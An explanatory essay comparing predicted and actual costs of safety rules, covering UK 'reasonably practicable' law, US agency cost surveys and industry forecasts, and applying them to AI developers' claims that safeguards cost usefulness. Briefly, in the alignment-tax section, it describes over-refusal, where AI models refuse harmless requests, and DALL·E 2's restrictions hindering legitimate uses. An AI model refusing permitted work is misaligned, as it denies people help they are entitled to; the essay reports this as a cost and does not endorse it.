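# Predicted and actual costs of safety rules, and what AI developers say safety costs

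## What a claimed safety cost is and where it enters the law

Governments make products and workplaces safer partly by requiring firms to take precautions, and someone has to predict what those precautions will cost before a rule takes effect. The firms that must comply usually know the most about the cost, but they also have the most to gain from a high estimate. Researchers have compared the predictions for past rules, mainly in pollution control and workplace safety, with the costs that firms later bore. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem. A company that builds a large AI model can add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or limiting who may use it. Some developers say that safeguards make their models less useful.

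Suppose a regulator proposes that every company offering a general-purpose chatbot must screen out requests for help with making biological weapons, and one developer replies that the screen will also block legitimate questions from biologists and nurses, that some customers will leave as a result, and that the rule will cost it £40 million a year. If the regulator accepts the figure, it lets the firm influence a rule that the firm will have to follow. If the regulator rejects the figure, it loses what may be the best-informed estimate it will get. It could also apply a discount, lowering the claimed cost before using it, but then it needs a reason for the size of the discount.

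### Terms for cost

The developer's £40 million is an *ex ante* estimate, a prediction of a rule's cost made before the rule takes effect. An *ex post* estimate of the cost is made after firms have complied. Suppose that two years on, an auditor goes through the developer's books and puts the cost at £20 million a year. That figure still contains a guess, because the auditor has to decide how much screening the developer would have done without the rule. If the company would have built half the screen anyway to protect its reputation, the rule caused only the other half of the expense.

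Both estimates concern the *compliance cost*, which is whatever a firm spends or gives up to meet a rule. Here that means the engineers' pay, the computing power that runs the screen, and the profit on customers who leave. A firm can prove the first two with invoices, but it has no invoice for the lost profit and can't show for certain why those customers left.

*Unit cost* is the cost per plant, per ton or per request, and *total cost* is the unit cost multiplied by the number of units the rule affects. If the screen costs a tenth of a penny per request and the chatbot handles 20 billion requests a year, the total cost is £20 million a year. A developer that expected 40 billion requests would have predicted £40 million, even with the correct unit cost. This is a quantity error, a wrong prediction of how much the rule would change, and anyone who compares only the totals could easily mistake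 it for an inflated unit cost.

### The gross disproportion test

Cost claims matter most where a legal duty depends on them, and British workplace safety law is a well-developed example. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists more often talk about reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, treats the two phrases as the same test. The person or firm with the duty is called the duty holder.

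The usual reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk", roughly how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes the duty only by showing a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

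An ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a measure when its benefits exceed its costs. *Edwards* instead presumes that the duty holder will take the measure, and the duty holder must prove otherwise. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even when its cost exceeds its benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously out of proportion, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

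HSE reads the word "gross" as a bias on the side of safety, and it relies on a remark by Lord Justice Tucker in the same case that cost should weigh less as the risk grows. It also gives a more practical reason for this bias. Estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise, and errors have worse consequences when the risk is large, so a stronger bias towards safety makes up for some of the imprecision.

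No court has settled how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE declines to offer a formula. Its principles for cost-benefit analysis do include some rules of thumb. HSE's nuclear directorate started from figures that HSE had submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times the benefits for high risks to the public.

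If the screen averts £10 million of harm a year and the regulator requires measures costing up to three times their benefit, the screen is required at its true cost of £20 million but not at the claimed £40 million. If the regulator had judged the risk serious enough for a factor of ten, the same exaggeration would have changed nothing. An inflated claim changes the outcome only when the true cost is already near the limit.

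HSE lets a duty holder count only the costs that are necessary and sufficient to put a measure in place, including installation, operation, maintenance and any temporary shutdown. The duty holder may also count lost productivity that results directly from the measure, and HSE's example is a new guard that makes a machine run less efficiently. This is about the closest workplace law comes to a safeguard that makes a chatbot less useful. Any savings from the measure must be subtracted from the total. The firm's ability to pay does not count, even for a struggling start-up, because HSE says it owes duty holders a level playing field.

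HSE also counts only the sacrifice that the duty holder itself bears. On a strict reading, if an AI model refuses to answer a nurse's question, the refusal counts only to the extent that the developer loses something, such as her subscription. If the refusal endangers a patient, a separate HSE rule applies, under which nobody should introduce a safety measure whose own risks, once properly controlled, still exceed the risks it prevents.

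Most decisions do not require this calculation. Inspectors usually compare what a firm does with "relevant good practice", the standards that HSE already accepts as satisfying the law. Cost was weighed when those standards were set, so inspectors do not weigh it again. The formal comparison applies to complex cases and to new technologies without settled good practice, which plainly include AI models. A claimed cost therefore carries the most weight in a field where regulators have the least experience to check it. One developer's voluntary safeguard does not establish good practice, since HSE tells its staff that a high standard at a few firms does not by itself become the legal standard.

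The gross disproportion test has weaker legal authority than its fame suggests. The lawyers Chris Elliott and Mike Appleby point out that Asquith found too little evidence in *Edwards* of either the risk or the sacrifice, so the court never compared the two. In 2011 the Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a case about factory noise and deafness, and split three to two. Robert O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, reads the majority as holding that the disproportion "need not be gross". Lord Mance, who found for the employers, called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. HSE has nevertheless kept the test in its guidance.

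Parliament may settle the matter, at least for the nuclear industry. In November 2025 the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review commissioned by the Prime Minister, recommended replacing "grossly disproportionate" with a test of what is proportionate. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of Burges Salmon, a law firm that had submitted a nearly identical one. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define the term in legislation for nuclear employers, to consult by the summer and to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. The document's summary of the case law applies "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit instead of the cost, which supports the complaint that people find the phrase hard to use. If "proportionate" came to mean that costs may not exceed benefits, the screen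 in the example would fail the test even at its true cost.

For AI models, all of this is still mostly a proposal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists ALARP among the risk-management tools of other safety-critical industries and warns that such practices can be difficult to carry over to general-purpose AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends ALARP for frontier AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that an advanced model is safe enough to deploy. The paper also points out that if a model carries even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity of the harm looks infinite. It offers ALARP as an answer, but a simple ratio of cost to harm does not work here, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm. A regulator would have to put a finite value on the risk before it could use claims about cost.

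### The alignment tax

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. AI researchers call the extra cost of a safe system over an equally advanced unsafe one the *alignment tax* (some writers say "safety tax"). *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance in this cost, as well as money. At one extreme, there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. At the other, alignment destroys all the system's usefulness, and the choice is between an unsafe system and none. According to the entry, reality is probably somewhere in between.

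Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while he worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the cost of aligning a model into three parts. A *performance tax* means that the aligned model scores lower on some task than the unaligned one. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of the alignment work, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay between having a raw model and having one fit to release.

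Leike proposes converting the performance tax into money by measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs, when it answers, to match the unaligned model's performance. A model that must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer uses double the computing, so its tax is 100%. In his second example, the model needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, which he counts as a 40% tax. The correct figure is 30%, because the unaligned model would also have made one attempt at each of those tasks. This honest mistake overstated the tax by a third. A developer can either leave its model slightly worse or pay for the computing that repairs it, so a claim that includes both counts the same loss twice.

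The other two taxes, development cost and delay, can fall as a company grows and learns. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so a developer can spread it over more requests. The alignment steps took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike warned that this trend might not last, since more capable models would need new techniques.

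Users feel the performance tax as a *helpfulness cost*, meaning worse answers or refusals of harmless requests, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Development costs and delays affect users only indirectly, through the price or the wait. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though he grants that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways.

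Leike's figures concern whether a developer can align its model and still compete with developers that do not, and he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. A regulator's question differs in two ways. First, a rule that binds every developer leaves customers with fewer alternatives, so each firm should lose less from departing customers than it would if it acted alone, though this difference shrinks if foreign rivals escape the rule. Second, Leike measures from an unaligned model, whereas HSE normally measures from the present situation. If a chatbot already refuses many dangerous requests, much of its alignment tax is already in HSE's baseline, and the claim should include only the additional loss from the new screen.

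After narrowing the claim, the regulator still has to decide whether to believe it. If firms habitually overstate the cost of safety rules, the regulator would have reason to discount a claim before examining its figures. Studies of past rules offer evidence on this, and the findings are less one-sided than industry or its critics tend to assume. It is harder to say whether those findings apply to AI. A regulator can look up the price of a chimney filter, but a chatbot's helpfulness has no price, and the developer making the claim usually runs the tests that measure it.

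## Studies comparing regulators' cost predictions with outcomes

Researchers have mostly checked the government's past cost predictions, and only occasionally those of firms. An agency usually publishes an estimate of compliance costs when it issues a major rule, and researchers can compare that estimate with what firms spent years later. Since the Reagan administration, American agencies have had to prepare such analyses for rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and many other countries now do something similar. Most of the evidence concerns two American agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces.

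These studies test agencies' estimates, so they bear only indirectly on an industry estimate such as a developer's claim that a screen will cost £40 million. Agencies and firms have different motives, and some economists have suspected officials of understating costs because they want to regulate. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, looked for this bias in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* and found no sign of it at either agency. They also point out that firms supply most of the data behind an agency's estimate, sometimes through trade associations or consultants, so an agency can inherit an industry's exaggerations. Industry's own forecasts have tended to be higher than agencies'.

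The comparisons also leave out some kinds of cost. Agencies routinely estimate what firms will spend on buying and running equipment, but they rarely try to estimate disrupted production, diverted management attention or the innovations a firm drops because its engineers are busy complying. Harrington and colleagues therefore distinguish whether an agency counted every cost from whether it correctly predicted the costs it did count, two questions that people often confuse, and they study only the second. The uncounted costs may be large. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) compares two estimates of the yearly cost of all American federal regulation. The White House budget office's estimate is $34 billion to $39 billion, which most people in the field accept is too low, while Mark Crain's estimate for the Small Business Administration, produced by another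 method, is $1 trillion. A chatbot that answers fewer questions because of a safeguard looks more like disrupted production than like the price of a filter, so even perfect predictions of filter costs would leave much of a developer's claim about the cost of safety unchecked.

### Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's comparison

The best-known result comes from the published version of the same study, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), which compared predictions with outcomes for 28 rules. The agency's prediction of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

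The 1999 working paper covers 25 rules and describes the method in more detail. Its abstract gives the number of rules with underestimated total costs as six, but its table and case list support only two. Six is the number of rules with underestimated unit costs. The figures below from the working paper follow the case list.

Harrington and colleagues searched the literature and talked to more than 50 environmental experts to find rules to study. A rule qualified if an agency with expertise in costing had predicted its cost and someone, usually an academic or independent analyst, had later made a fairly detailed estimate of the outcome. Several experts were sure that such evidence existed for a particular rule, but the economists could not find it. They found ten rules from the EPA, eight from OSHA, four from California and three from abroad, including the charges for driving into the centres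 of Singapore and Bergen, Norway. They thought the list was reasonably complete for American federal rules but had no confidence that it was for other countries.

The later estimates used such different methods that an average error would have meant little, so the study sorted the predictions into categories. A prediction counted as accurate if the later estimate fell within the agency's own stated margin of error, or within 25 per cent either side of its single figure. For example, a single figure of $100 million was accurate if the later estimate was between $75 million and $125 million. This standard is generous, and it ignores the size of a miss, so a rule that cost 30 per cent less than predicted counts the same as one that cost 80 per cent less.

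Some of the sorting also rested on judgement. For example, nobody had recalculated the cost of EPA's rule on leaded petrol. The economists classed the prediction as accurate because refiners had phased out leaded petrol faster than expected and the price gap between leaded and unleaded had narrowed roughly as EPA predicted. This reasoning is sensible, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of predicted and actual costs.

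### Unit costs and quantity errors

Harrington and colleagues found, however, that unit cost estimates for EPA and OSHA rules were often accurate, and that the inaccurate ones were too high about as often as too low. Among the 18 federal rules in the working paper's case list, the estimate was too high for six, too low for six and about right for six.

Errors in predicted quantity must therefore explain why agencies overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them. For nine of those 18 rules, the agency overestimated how much pollution or exposure the rule would remove, and it underestimated this for only one.

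Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with an invented industry of 100 plants, each emitting 100 units of pollution a day. A rule will cut each plant's emissions to 25 units a day, and the agency expects this to cost $200,000 per plant. The table shows five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Plants | Cost per plant | Total cost | Pollution removed per day | Cost per unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
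| As the agency predicted | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million | 7,500 | $2,667 |
| Plants comply at half the price | 100 | $100,000 | $10 million | 7,500 | $1,333 |
| The industry has 150 plants | 150 | $200,000 | $30 million | 11,250 | $2,667 |
| Plants emitted only 50 units before the rule | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million | 2,500 | $8,000 |
| Plants cut emissions only to 50 units | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million | 5,000 | $4,000 |
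| The industry has 200 plants, which emitted only 50 units and comply at half the price | 200 | $100,000 | $20 million | 5,000 | $4,000 |

People who complain that agencies overestimate costs are usually thinking of plants that complied for half the predicted cost. In the bottom row, the agency predicted the total cost exactly, but its estimate was twice the actual cost per plant and a third below the actual cost per unit of pollution. The same prediction was therefore too high, too low or exactly right, depending on the measure used.

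Several real rules resemble the rows about quantity. In 1972 OSHA limited asbestos in workplace air, and its consultant considerably overestimated how much asbestos workers were breathing in. According to a later reanalysis, this doubled the estimated cost. In 1976 OSHA set a standard for coke ovens, which steelmakers use to turn coal into fuel. Its consultant had expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million in total. A survey later found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they had not fully complied.

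OSHA predicted that its 1978 lead standard would make firms spend $150 million on equipment to clean the air in their plants, but by 1994 they had spent about $20 million. They had mostly protected workers with hygiene measures and protective gear, and the air in the plants still contained more lead than the standard allowed. Harrington and colleagues classify this as a case where OSHA underestimated the unit cost. Cleaning the air was more expensive than OSHA thought, so firms avoided doing it and spent far less in total than forecast. For five of the 12 rules in the working paper whose total cost regulators overestimated, the unit cost estimate was accurate or too low.

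In cases like these the agency overestimated the benefits as well. "Society pays less, and it gets less," the economists write. If workers were breathing less asbestos than the consultant assumed, the rule removed less of it and prevented fewer cancers than predicted. If steelmakers did not comply with the coke oven standard, their workers did not get its protection, so the standard was not a bargain even though it cost less than predicted.

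The difference between quantity errors and unit cost errors matters for tests that compare cost with benefit, such as the gross disproportion test. The developer in the earlier example expected twice as many requests as it received, so it predicted a cost of £40 million and paid £20 million. If the regulator used the same traffic forecast to predict that the screen would avert £20 million of harm, the screen would actually avert £10 million. The cost is twice the benefit in both the forecast and the outcome. A regulator who halved the predicted cost because total costs are usually overestimated, but left the benefit alone, would wrongly conclude that the two were equal. A discount for quantity errors therefore has to apply to both cost and benefit, so it mostly cancels out. Only an error in the unit cost changes the ratio, and for federal rules the predicted unit costs were sometimes too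 high and sometimes too low.

Agencies seem to have become better at predicting quantities. The working paper's five federal rules from before 1981 were all OSHA's, and the agency overestimated the total cost of all five and the quantity for four. For the 13 later federal rules, agencies overestimated the quantity for five, underestimated it for one and got it about right for seven. Unit cost estimates showed no such improvement, with two too high and two too low before 1981, and four too high and four too low afterwards. OSHA in the 1970s was a new agency writing its first standards with poor information about the workplaces it covered, and an AI regulator would start in much the same position.

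### Other surveys of agency estimates

In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011), an EPA economist, reviewed the existing surveys and knew of none in which underestimates of cost outnumbered overestimates.

In 1980 a consulting firm, Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, compared EPA's forecasts of capital spending with what industries had spent in the mid-1970s. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a body that advised Congress, reviewed eight OSHA rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published the largest of these studies in 2005. It covered 47 rules from five agencies, though only 40 had figures that could be compared. Outside the United States, MacLeod and colleagues (2006) examined eight British rules for the UK environment ministry, and Oosterhuis and colleagues (2006) examined European Union directives for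 the European Commission. Oosterhuis and colleagues also reported on a Dutch series that compared 1989 predictions for eight environmental policies with a national institute's later estimates. Anderson and Sherwood (2002) studied how EPA's rules on vehicles and fuels affected prices.

Morgenstern (2018), who co-wrote the 25-rule study, reviewed nine new studies that Resources for the Future had organised. His paper, *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, draws 34 comparisons from them. Only 12 concern cost, and the other 22 concern benefits or how well the rule worked, though people sometimes describe all 34 as tests of cost estimates.

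| Survey | Sample | How the agency's cost estimate turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett (1980) | Capital spending under five EPA rules | Too high for 3 |
| OTA (1995) | Eight OSHA rules | Too high wherever there were figures, according to Simpson |
| Harrington and colleagues (2000) | 28 rules, mostly American | Too high for 14, too low for 3 |
| Anderson and Sherwood (2002) | 17 EPA rules on fuels and vehicles | Predicted price rises too high in most cases |
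| OMB (2005) | 40 American rules | Too high for 16, too low for 12, accurate for 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues (2006) | Eight UK rules | Too high for 5, too low for 2, accurate for 1 |
| Oosterhuis and colleagues (2006) | Five EU directives | At least double the outcome for 4, about right for 1 |
| Dutch series | Eight national policies | Too high for 5; 13 per cent too high in total |
| Morgenstern (2018) | 12 cost comparisons | Too high for 10, too low for 2 |

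The table's nine rows are not fully independent evidence. OMB took nine of its cases from Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, who had taken six of their eight OSHA cases from OTA. Harrington and Morgenstern were also among MacLeod's co-authors. Simpson says that several of the surveys, including his own, mostly recombine older studies.

OTA's row is also doubtful. Simpson reports that the estimate exceeded the outcome in every case where OTA gave numbers. But Harrington and colleagues, using the same OTA review, report that hospitals spent modestly more than OSHA had predicted on controlling ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise equipment. Hospital managers worried about long-term health effects and lawsuits, so they did more than the rule required. Harrington and colleagues also report that a rule on the powered platforms builders use on tall buildings, which OSHA expected to save $1.7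 million a year, saved at most $600,000 and may have cost money. OTA's cases still lean heavily towards overestimates, but not all of them are overestimates.

OMB's sample is the largest, and its result is the closest to even, with 16 rules costing less than predicted and 12 costing more. Tossing a fair coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time. A split at least as uneven as the 14 to 3 in the published study by Harrington and colleagues would occur only about once in 80 sets of 17 tosses. Both calculations treat the rules as a random sample, which they were not.

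The Dutch predictions were the most accurate. They added up to slightly more than €12 billion, and only one of the eight was at least double the actual cost. Oosterhuis and colleagues credit the Netherlands' unusually good statistics and studies.

Morgenstern lists ten overestimates and two underestimates, but nine of the overestimates come from two studies. One study covers five efficiency standards for household appliances, and the other covers a single programme of loans to sewage works in four states. Counted by study, there are three overestimates and two underestimates. Morgenstern also has doubts about both groups of results. The team that studied appliances credited the rules with every fall in price beyond the government's forecast, including falls that ordinary technical progress would have caused. It also relied partly on laboratory tests, which may miss problems that appear in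 use. Owners of one type of washing machine later won compensation because the machines grew mould. For the loan programme, the researchers had to measure cost by the loans that towns requested, and a town may ask for more than it needs.

Morgenstern also uses the 25 per cent band, but measures it from the outcome instead of the prediction. If an agency predicts $100 million and firms spend $78 million, the prediction is accurate by the working paper's definition but an overestimate by his. If firms spend $130 million, it is an underestimate by the working paper's definition but accurate by his. His definition therefore produces slightly more overestimates and slightly fewer underestimates from the same data.

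His 22 comparisons of benefits support the point about quantity. The agency overestimated the benefits or effectiveness in ten, underestimated them in six and was accurate in six. Five of the six underestimates are for the appliances. An EPA rule for pulp and paper mills reduced chloroform almost exactly as the agency had forecast. Emissions of volatile organic compounds, a wider group of chemicals, fell by only about half as much as EPA expected, and the researchers detected no fall in fine particles. In at least one case EPA had overlooked reductions that firms had already made under state rules or voluntary schemes, so it overestimated both the cost and the effect of the new rule. An AI regulator could easily make this mistake, because developers already run safeguards voluntarily and change them often.

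Overall, Morgenstern describes only a "slight tendency" to overestimate both costs and benefits. He says the cases are too few and their methods too different for statistical inference.

### Simpson's objection

Simpson accepts that agencies overestimate costs more often than they underestimate them, but denies that this shows a bias. In statistics, an estimate is unbiased if it is right on average across all possible outcomes, but it can still be too high most of the time. Suppose nine rules in ten cost £10 million, the tenth costs £110 million, and nobody can tell beforehand which will be the expensive one. The average cost is £20 million, so an agency that predicts £20 million for every rule is right on average but too high nine times out of ten.

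Simpson gives reasons to expect costs to follow a lopsided pattern like this. One is that agencies calculate the total by multiplying a unit cost by a number of units, and both are uncertain. In the simplest case he considers, each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the product averages a quarter. The probability that the product falls below some value *z* is *z* − *z* ln *z*, which is 0.597 when *z* is a quarter. So an agency that always predicted the true average would overestimate the cost about 60 per cent of the time. The product is large only when both numbers are large, which is rare, and those rare cases pull the average up. He gets nearly the same percentage from a standard economic model of what a firm loses when it has to cut its emissions. He also suggests that firms usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally fail badly.

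Under the 25 per cent band that the surveys use, an agency that always predicted a quarter in Simpson's example would be too high 50 per cent of the time, about right 18 per cent and too low 32 per cent. OMB's rules divide into 40, 30 and 30 per cent, so the mild skew in his example is more than enough to produce OMB's small surplus of overestimates without any bias. It does not easily explain the split of 14 overestimates to 3 underestimates, because among 17 misses it would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 20.

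A stronger skew would fit better, but it requires a few rules that cost far more than the agency predicted. In the 25-rule list the only two underestimates of total cost were EPA's ban on the pesticide aldicarb and OSHA's rule on powered platforms, both comparatively small. A better candidate among Morgenstern's cases is EPA's requirement that refiners blend biofuels into petrol and diesel, which they could meet by buying credits. In 2013 and 2014 the prices of those credits rose to as much as 15 times EPA's cost estimates. Speculation probably explains part of the peak, and the researchers regarded the credit price as an upper limit on the cost, but the average price was also well above the forecast. One underestimate on that scale could outweigh many modest overestimates.

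Many surveys also report the average ratio of predicted to actual cost, which is usually well above one. Simpson shows with an example that this average is misleading too. In the example, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency predicts the average, 100. The ratio of prediction to outcome is 2 if the rule costs 50 and two-thirds if it costs 150. These ratios average 1.33, which looks as though the agency overestimates costs by a third, although its prediction was right on average. This happens because the uncertain number is the denominator, so a low outcome raises the ratio by more than a high outcome equally far from the prediction lowers it. It is an instance of Jensen's inequality. The ratio has no upper limit as the outcome approaches zero, and OTA thought that two of OSHA's rules might have cost nothing or even saved money. Dividing the outcome by the prediction instead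 removes the problem, because the ratios are then 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.

Instead of counts and ratios, Simpson proposes a regression, which fits a straight line through the pairs of figures:

predicted cost = α + β × later estimate of cost + error

If the predictions are unbiased, α should be 0 and β should be 1. Using 18 rules, he estimated α at −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and β at 0.948 (standard error 0.084). Both estimates are within one standard error of the unbiased values. The line explains about 89 per cent of the variation in the predictions.

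Simpson's result is weaker than it looks. With that standard error, a slope of 0.948 is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any true value from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the study could easily miss a moderate bias. The direction of the regression is also a problem. If the agency uses its information well, its errors should be unrelated to its predictions but related to the outcomes, since a surprisingly high outcome is high partly because of the error. Regressing predictions on outcomes, as Simpson did, therefore pushes the slope below 1 even if the agency has no bias. Regressing outcomes on predictions avoids this problem, and the reported figures imply a slope of 0.94 with almost the same standard error. That is also compatible with 1, so his conclusion still holds. But a slope below 1 hints that agencies predict slightly too little in his version and slightly too much in the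 reversed one, and eighteen rules are too few to settle which is right.

These 18 are not typical either. Simpson could use only seven of the 28 rules in the published study by Harrington and colleagues, because he could not find clear figures for the others' total cost both before and after. He took three more from MacLeod and colleagues. The remaining eight are the Dutch policies, whose cost estimates are known for their accuracy. Only one EPA rule had usable figures. Simpson calls this a "convenience sample" and suspects that the rules with good figures both before and after were the ones that somebody had analysed carefully in the first place. In the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), he adds that failing to find a bias in a few noisy figures is not a strong reason to believe there is none.

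His figures show the size of the errors more clearly than their direction. The ratio of prediction to outcome runs from 0.2 to 11.2, so one agency predicted about a fifth of the eventual cost and another predicted 11 times the cost. The straight line still fits well because the most expensive rules dominate it. Simpson concludes that the problem with agency estimates may be inaccuracy more than bias in one direction, so he thinks it is premature to reduce every estimate. Cutting each of these 18 predictions by a third would leave several of them far off and worsen the one that was already far too low.

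### How researchers chose the rules

Nobody has compared predictions with outcomes for a random sample of rules. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock, whom Morgenstern quotes, say that agencies take little interest in these comparisons and that academics may choose rules that are likely to produce a publishable finding. A rule that cost a tenth of the forecast is easier to write about than one that cost roughly what the agency expected.

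The clearest example of overrepresentation is rules that use markets, for instance by letting firms trade permits to pollute, which make up a tiny fraction of regulation but 8 of the 25 rules in the working paper. Harrington and colleagues offer two reasons. Permit prices are public, so the later cost is easy to find, and economists, who do most of the studies, invented the idea and are proud of it, "much as a parent has a proprietary interest in his child's school performance". The predicted unit cost was too high for seven of the eight, and the economists worried that they had picked rules especially prone to overestimation.

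Excluding those eight rules substantially changes the result for unit costs. Across all 25 rules, predicted unit costs were too high for 12 and too low for 6. Among the 17 conventional rules that remain, they were too high for five, too low for six and about right for six. Overestimates of total costs still outnumbered underestimates by eight to two, with three predictions accurate and four unclassifiable. If a regulator orders every developer to install a particular screen, the conventional rules are the closer comparison, and they don't support lowering the predicted unit cost.

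Because the list is so short, smaller choices also affect the results. Harrington and colleagues left out an American rule requiring an extra brake light on cars, which cost about twice the forecast, because they were studying only environmental and workplace rules. For the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, they used an early analysis, which was too high, reasoning that it had influenced the decision to sign the international treaty. A revised analysis two years later was fairly accurate. The second phase of EPA's programme to cut sulphur dioxide had not begun when they wrote, so they compared one forecast with a newer one and counted the older forecast as too high. Morgenstern lists the cost of that phase as an underestimate, citing a later study that compared the outcome with a model of the cheapest possible solution and found that almost a quarter of the generating units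 had not chosen the cheapest way to comply. The two verdicts therefore do not measure quite the same thing, but each survey's table gives only a one-word verdict.

Morgenstern and his colleagues tried to avoid selection bias. They first planned to study whole classes of rules, such as every limit that EPA had set on toxic air pollution under one section of the Clean Air Act, but the data were not good enough. Instead, they held competitions for research proposals and chose winners partly for originality, which is a poor way to get a representative sample of rules.

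As OMB noted, nobody can check the predicted cost of a rule that an agency never issued. If an agency drops a rule because it predicts an enormous cost, no survey will include that prediction, even if firms could have complied for very little. The surveys may therefore miss the overestimates that did the most damage.

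## Industry's own predictions, with four case histories

Far fewer researchers have checked firms' own forecasts. Four studies usually serve as the evidence, but one of them is mostly about agencies and their consultants.

The oldest study is the 1980 report by Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, who tested both industry's and EPA's forecasts of capital spending. According to Simpson, industry's forecast was too high for four of the five rules and EPA's for three. A sixth comparison, of new car prices, was ambiguous. EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 per cent below the spending that industries later reported to 156 per cent above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The weak part of the study is the reported spending, which came partly from a Census Bureau survey that recorded what industries spent on air or water pollution without linking it to particular rules. Harrington and colleagues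 call the survey's suitability for this purpose "highly debatable".

*Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002) compared forecast and actual price rises for six fuel-quality rules and eleven vehicle-emission rules. Forecasts by EPA, industry and other interested parties all tended to be too high. EPA's were generally well below the others and overshot by the least. The study measured prices, though, which can rise by less than a rule costs. *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, records the manufacturers' complaint that competition sometimes stops them from passing on the whole cost.

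Bailey, Haq and Gouldson (2002), in *Mind the gap!*, examined the cost estimates that industry presented during negotiations over environmental rules. Simpson reports that these were consistently higher than the later costs. The research came from the Stockholm Environment Institute and has appeared more than once, so counting publications would overstate the evidence against industry. IVM and Ecologic's *Literature review on ex-post assessment of costs to business of environmental policies* (2005), which European research institutes compiled for the European Commission, lists a 2001 paper by Haq and others as "largely identical" to the institute's 1999 report. It also lists *Cry wolf*, a 2004 report by the International Chemical Secretariat that relies mainly on the 1999 report, Hodges's list (the fourth of the usual studies) and the work of Harrington and colleagues.

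Firms also put fewer cost figures on the record than their reputation suggests. GAO found that car makers generally did not comment on the cost of proposed rules, and supplied little supporting data when they did, unless the rule was significant and controversial. They did not want to appear to oppose safety or clean air because of the expense. A 1974 law also required any manufacturer that tried to block a vehicle safety standard because of its cost to submit full cost information, and none had tried to block one on those grounds since at least 1980.

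When car makers gave cost estimates, these were usually higher than those of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards. NHTSA expected a driver's air bag to cost $220, while industry forecast more than twice that. Air bags sold separately on 1992 models had prices spread across the range between the two forecasts. GAO could not determine whether agencies' or industry's estimates were generally closer, because manufacturers include most of these costs in the price of the car.

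### The Hodges list

The most quoted result comes from *Falling Prices* (Hodges 1997), a briefing paper for the Economic Policy Institute. Hodges collected twelve estimates of the cost of environmental and workplace rules. All twelve exceeded the later figure, and eleven were more than double it. Simpson describes them as industry's estimates. But Hodges and the economist Eban Goodstein also discussed the cases in a 1997 article in *The American Prospect*, a political magazine, and according to the article, someone other than industry usually made the forecast. The article describes eleven comparisons, counting OSHA's and EPA's coke oven rules separately.

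| Case | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Figure set against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | OSHA's consultant | More than double the later figure | Two later studies |
| Benzene | Chemical industry | $350,000 a plant | None; plants switched to other chemicals |
| CFCs in general | EPA | $3.55 a kilogram | $2.45 a kilogram, a 1993 forecast |
| CFCs in car air conditioners | Car makers | $650 to $1,200 a car | $40 to $400 a car |
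| Coke ovens, OSHA | OSHA's contractor | $200 million to over $1 billion | $160 million |
| Coke ovens, EPA | EPA | About $4 billion | $250 million to $400 million, a 1991 forecast |
| Cotton dust | OSHA's consultant | $700 million a year | $83 million a year |
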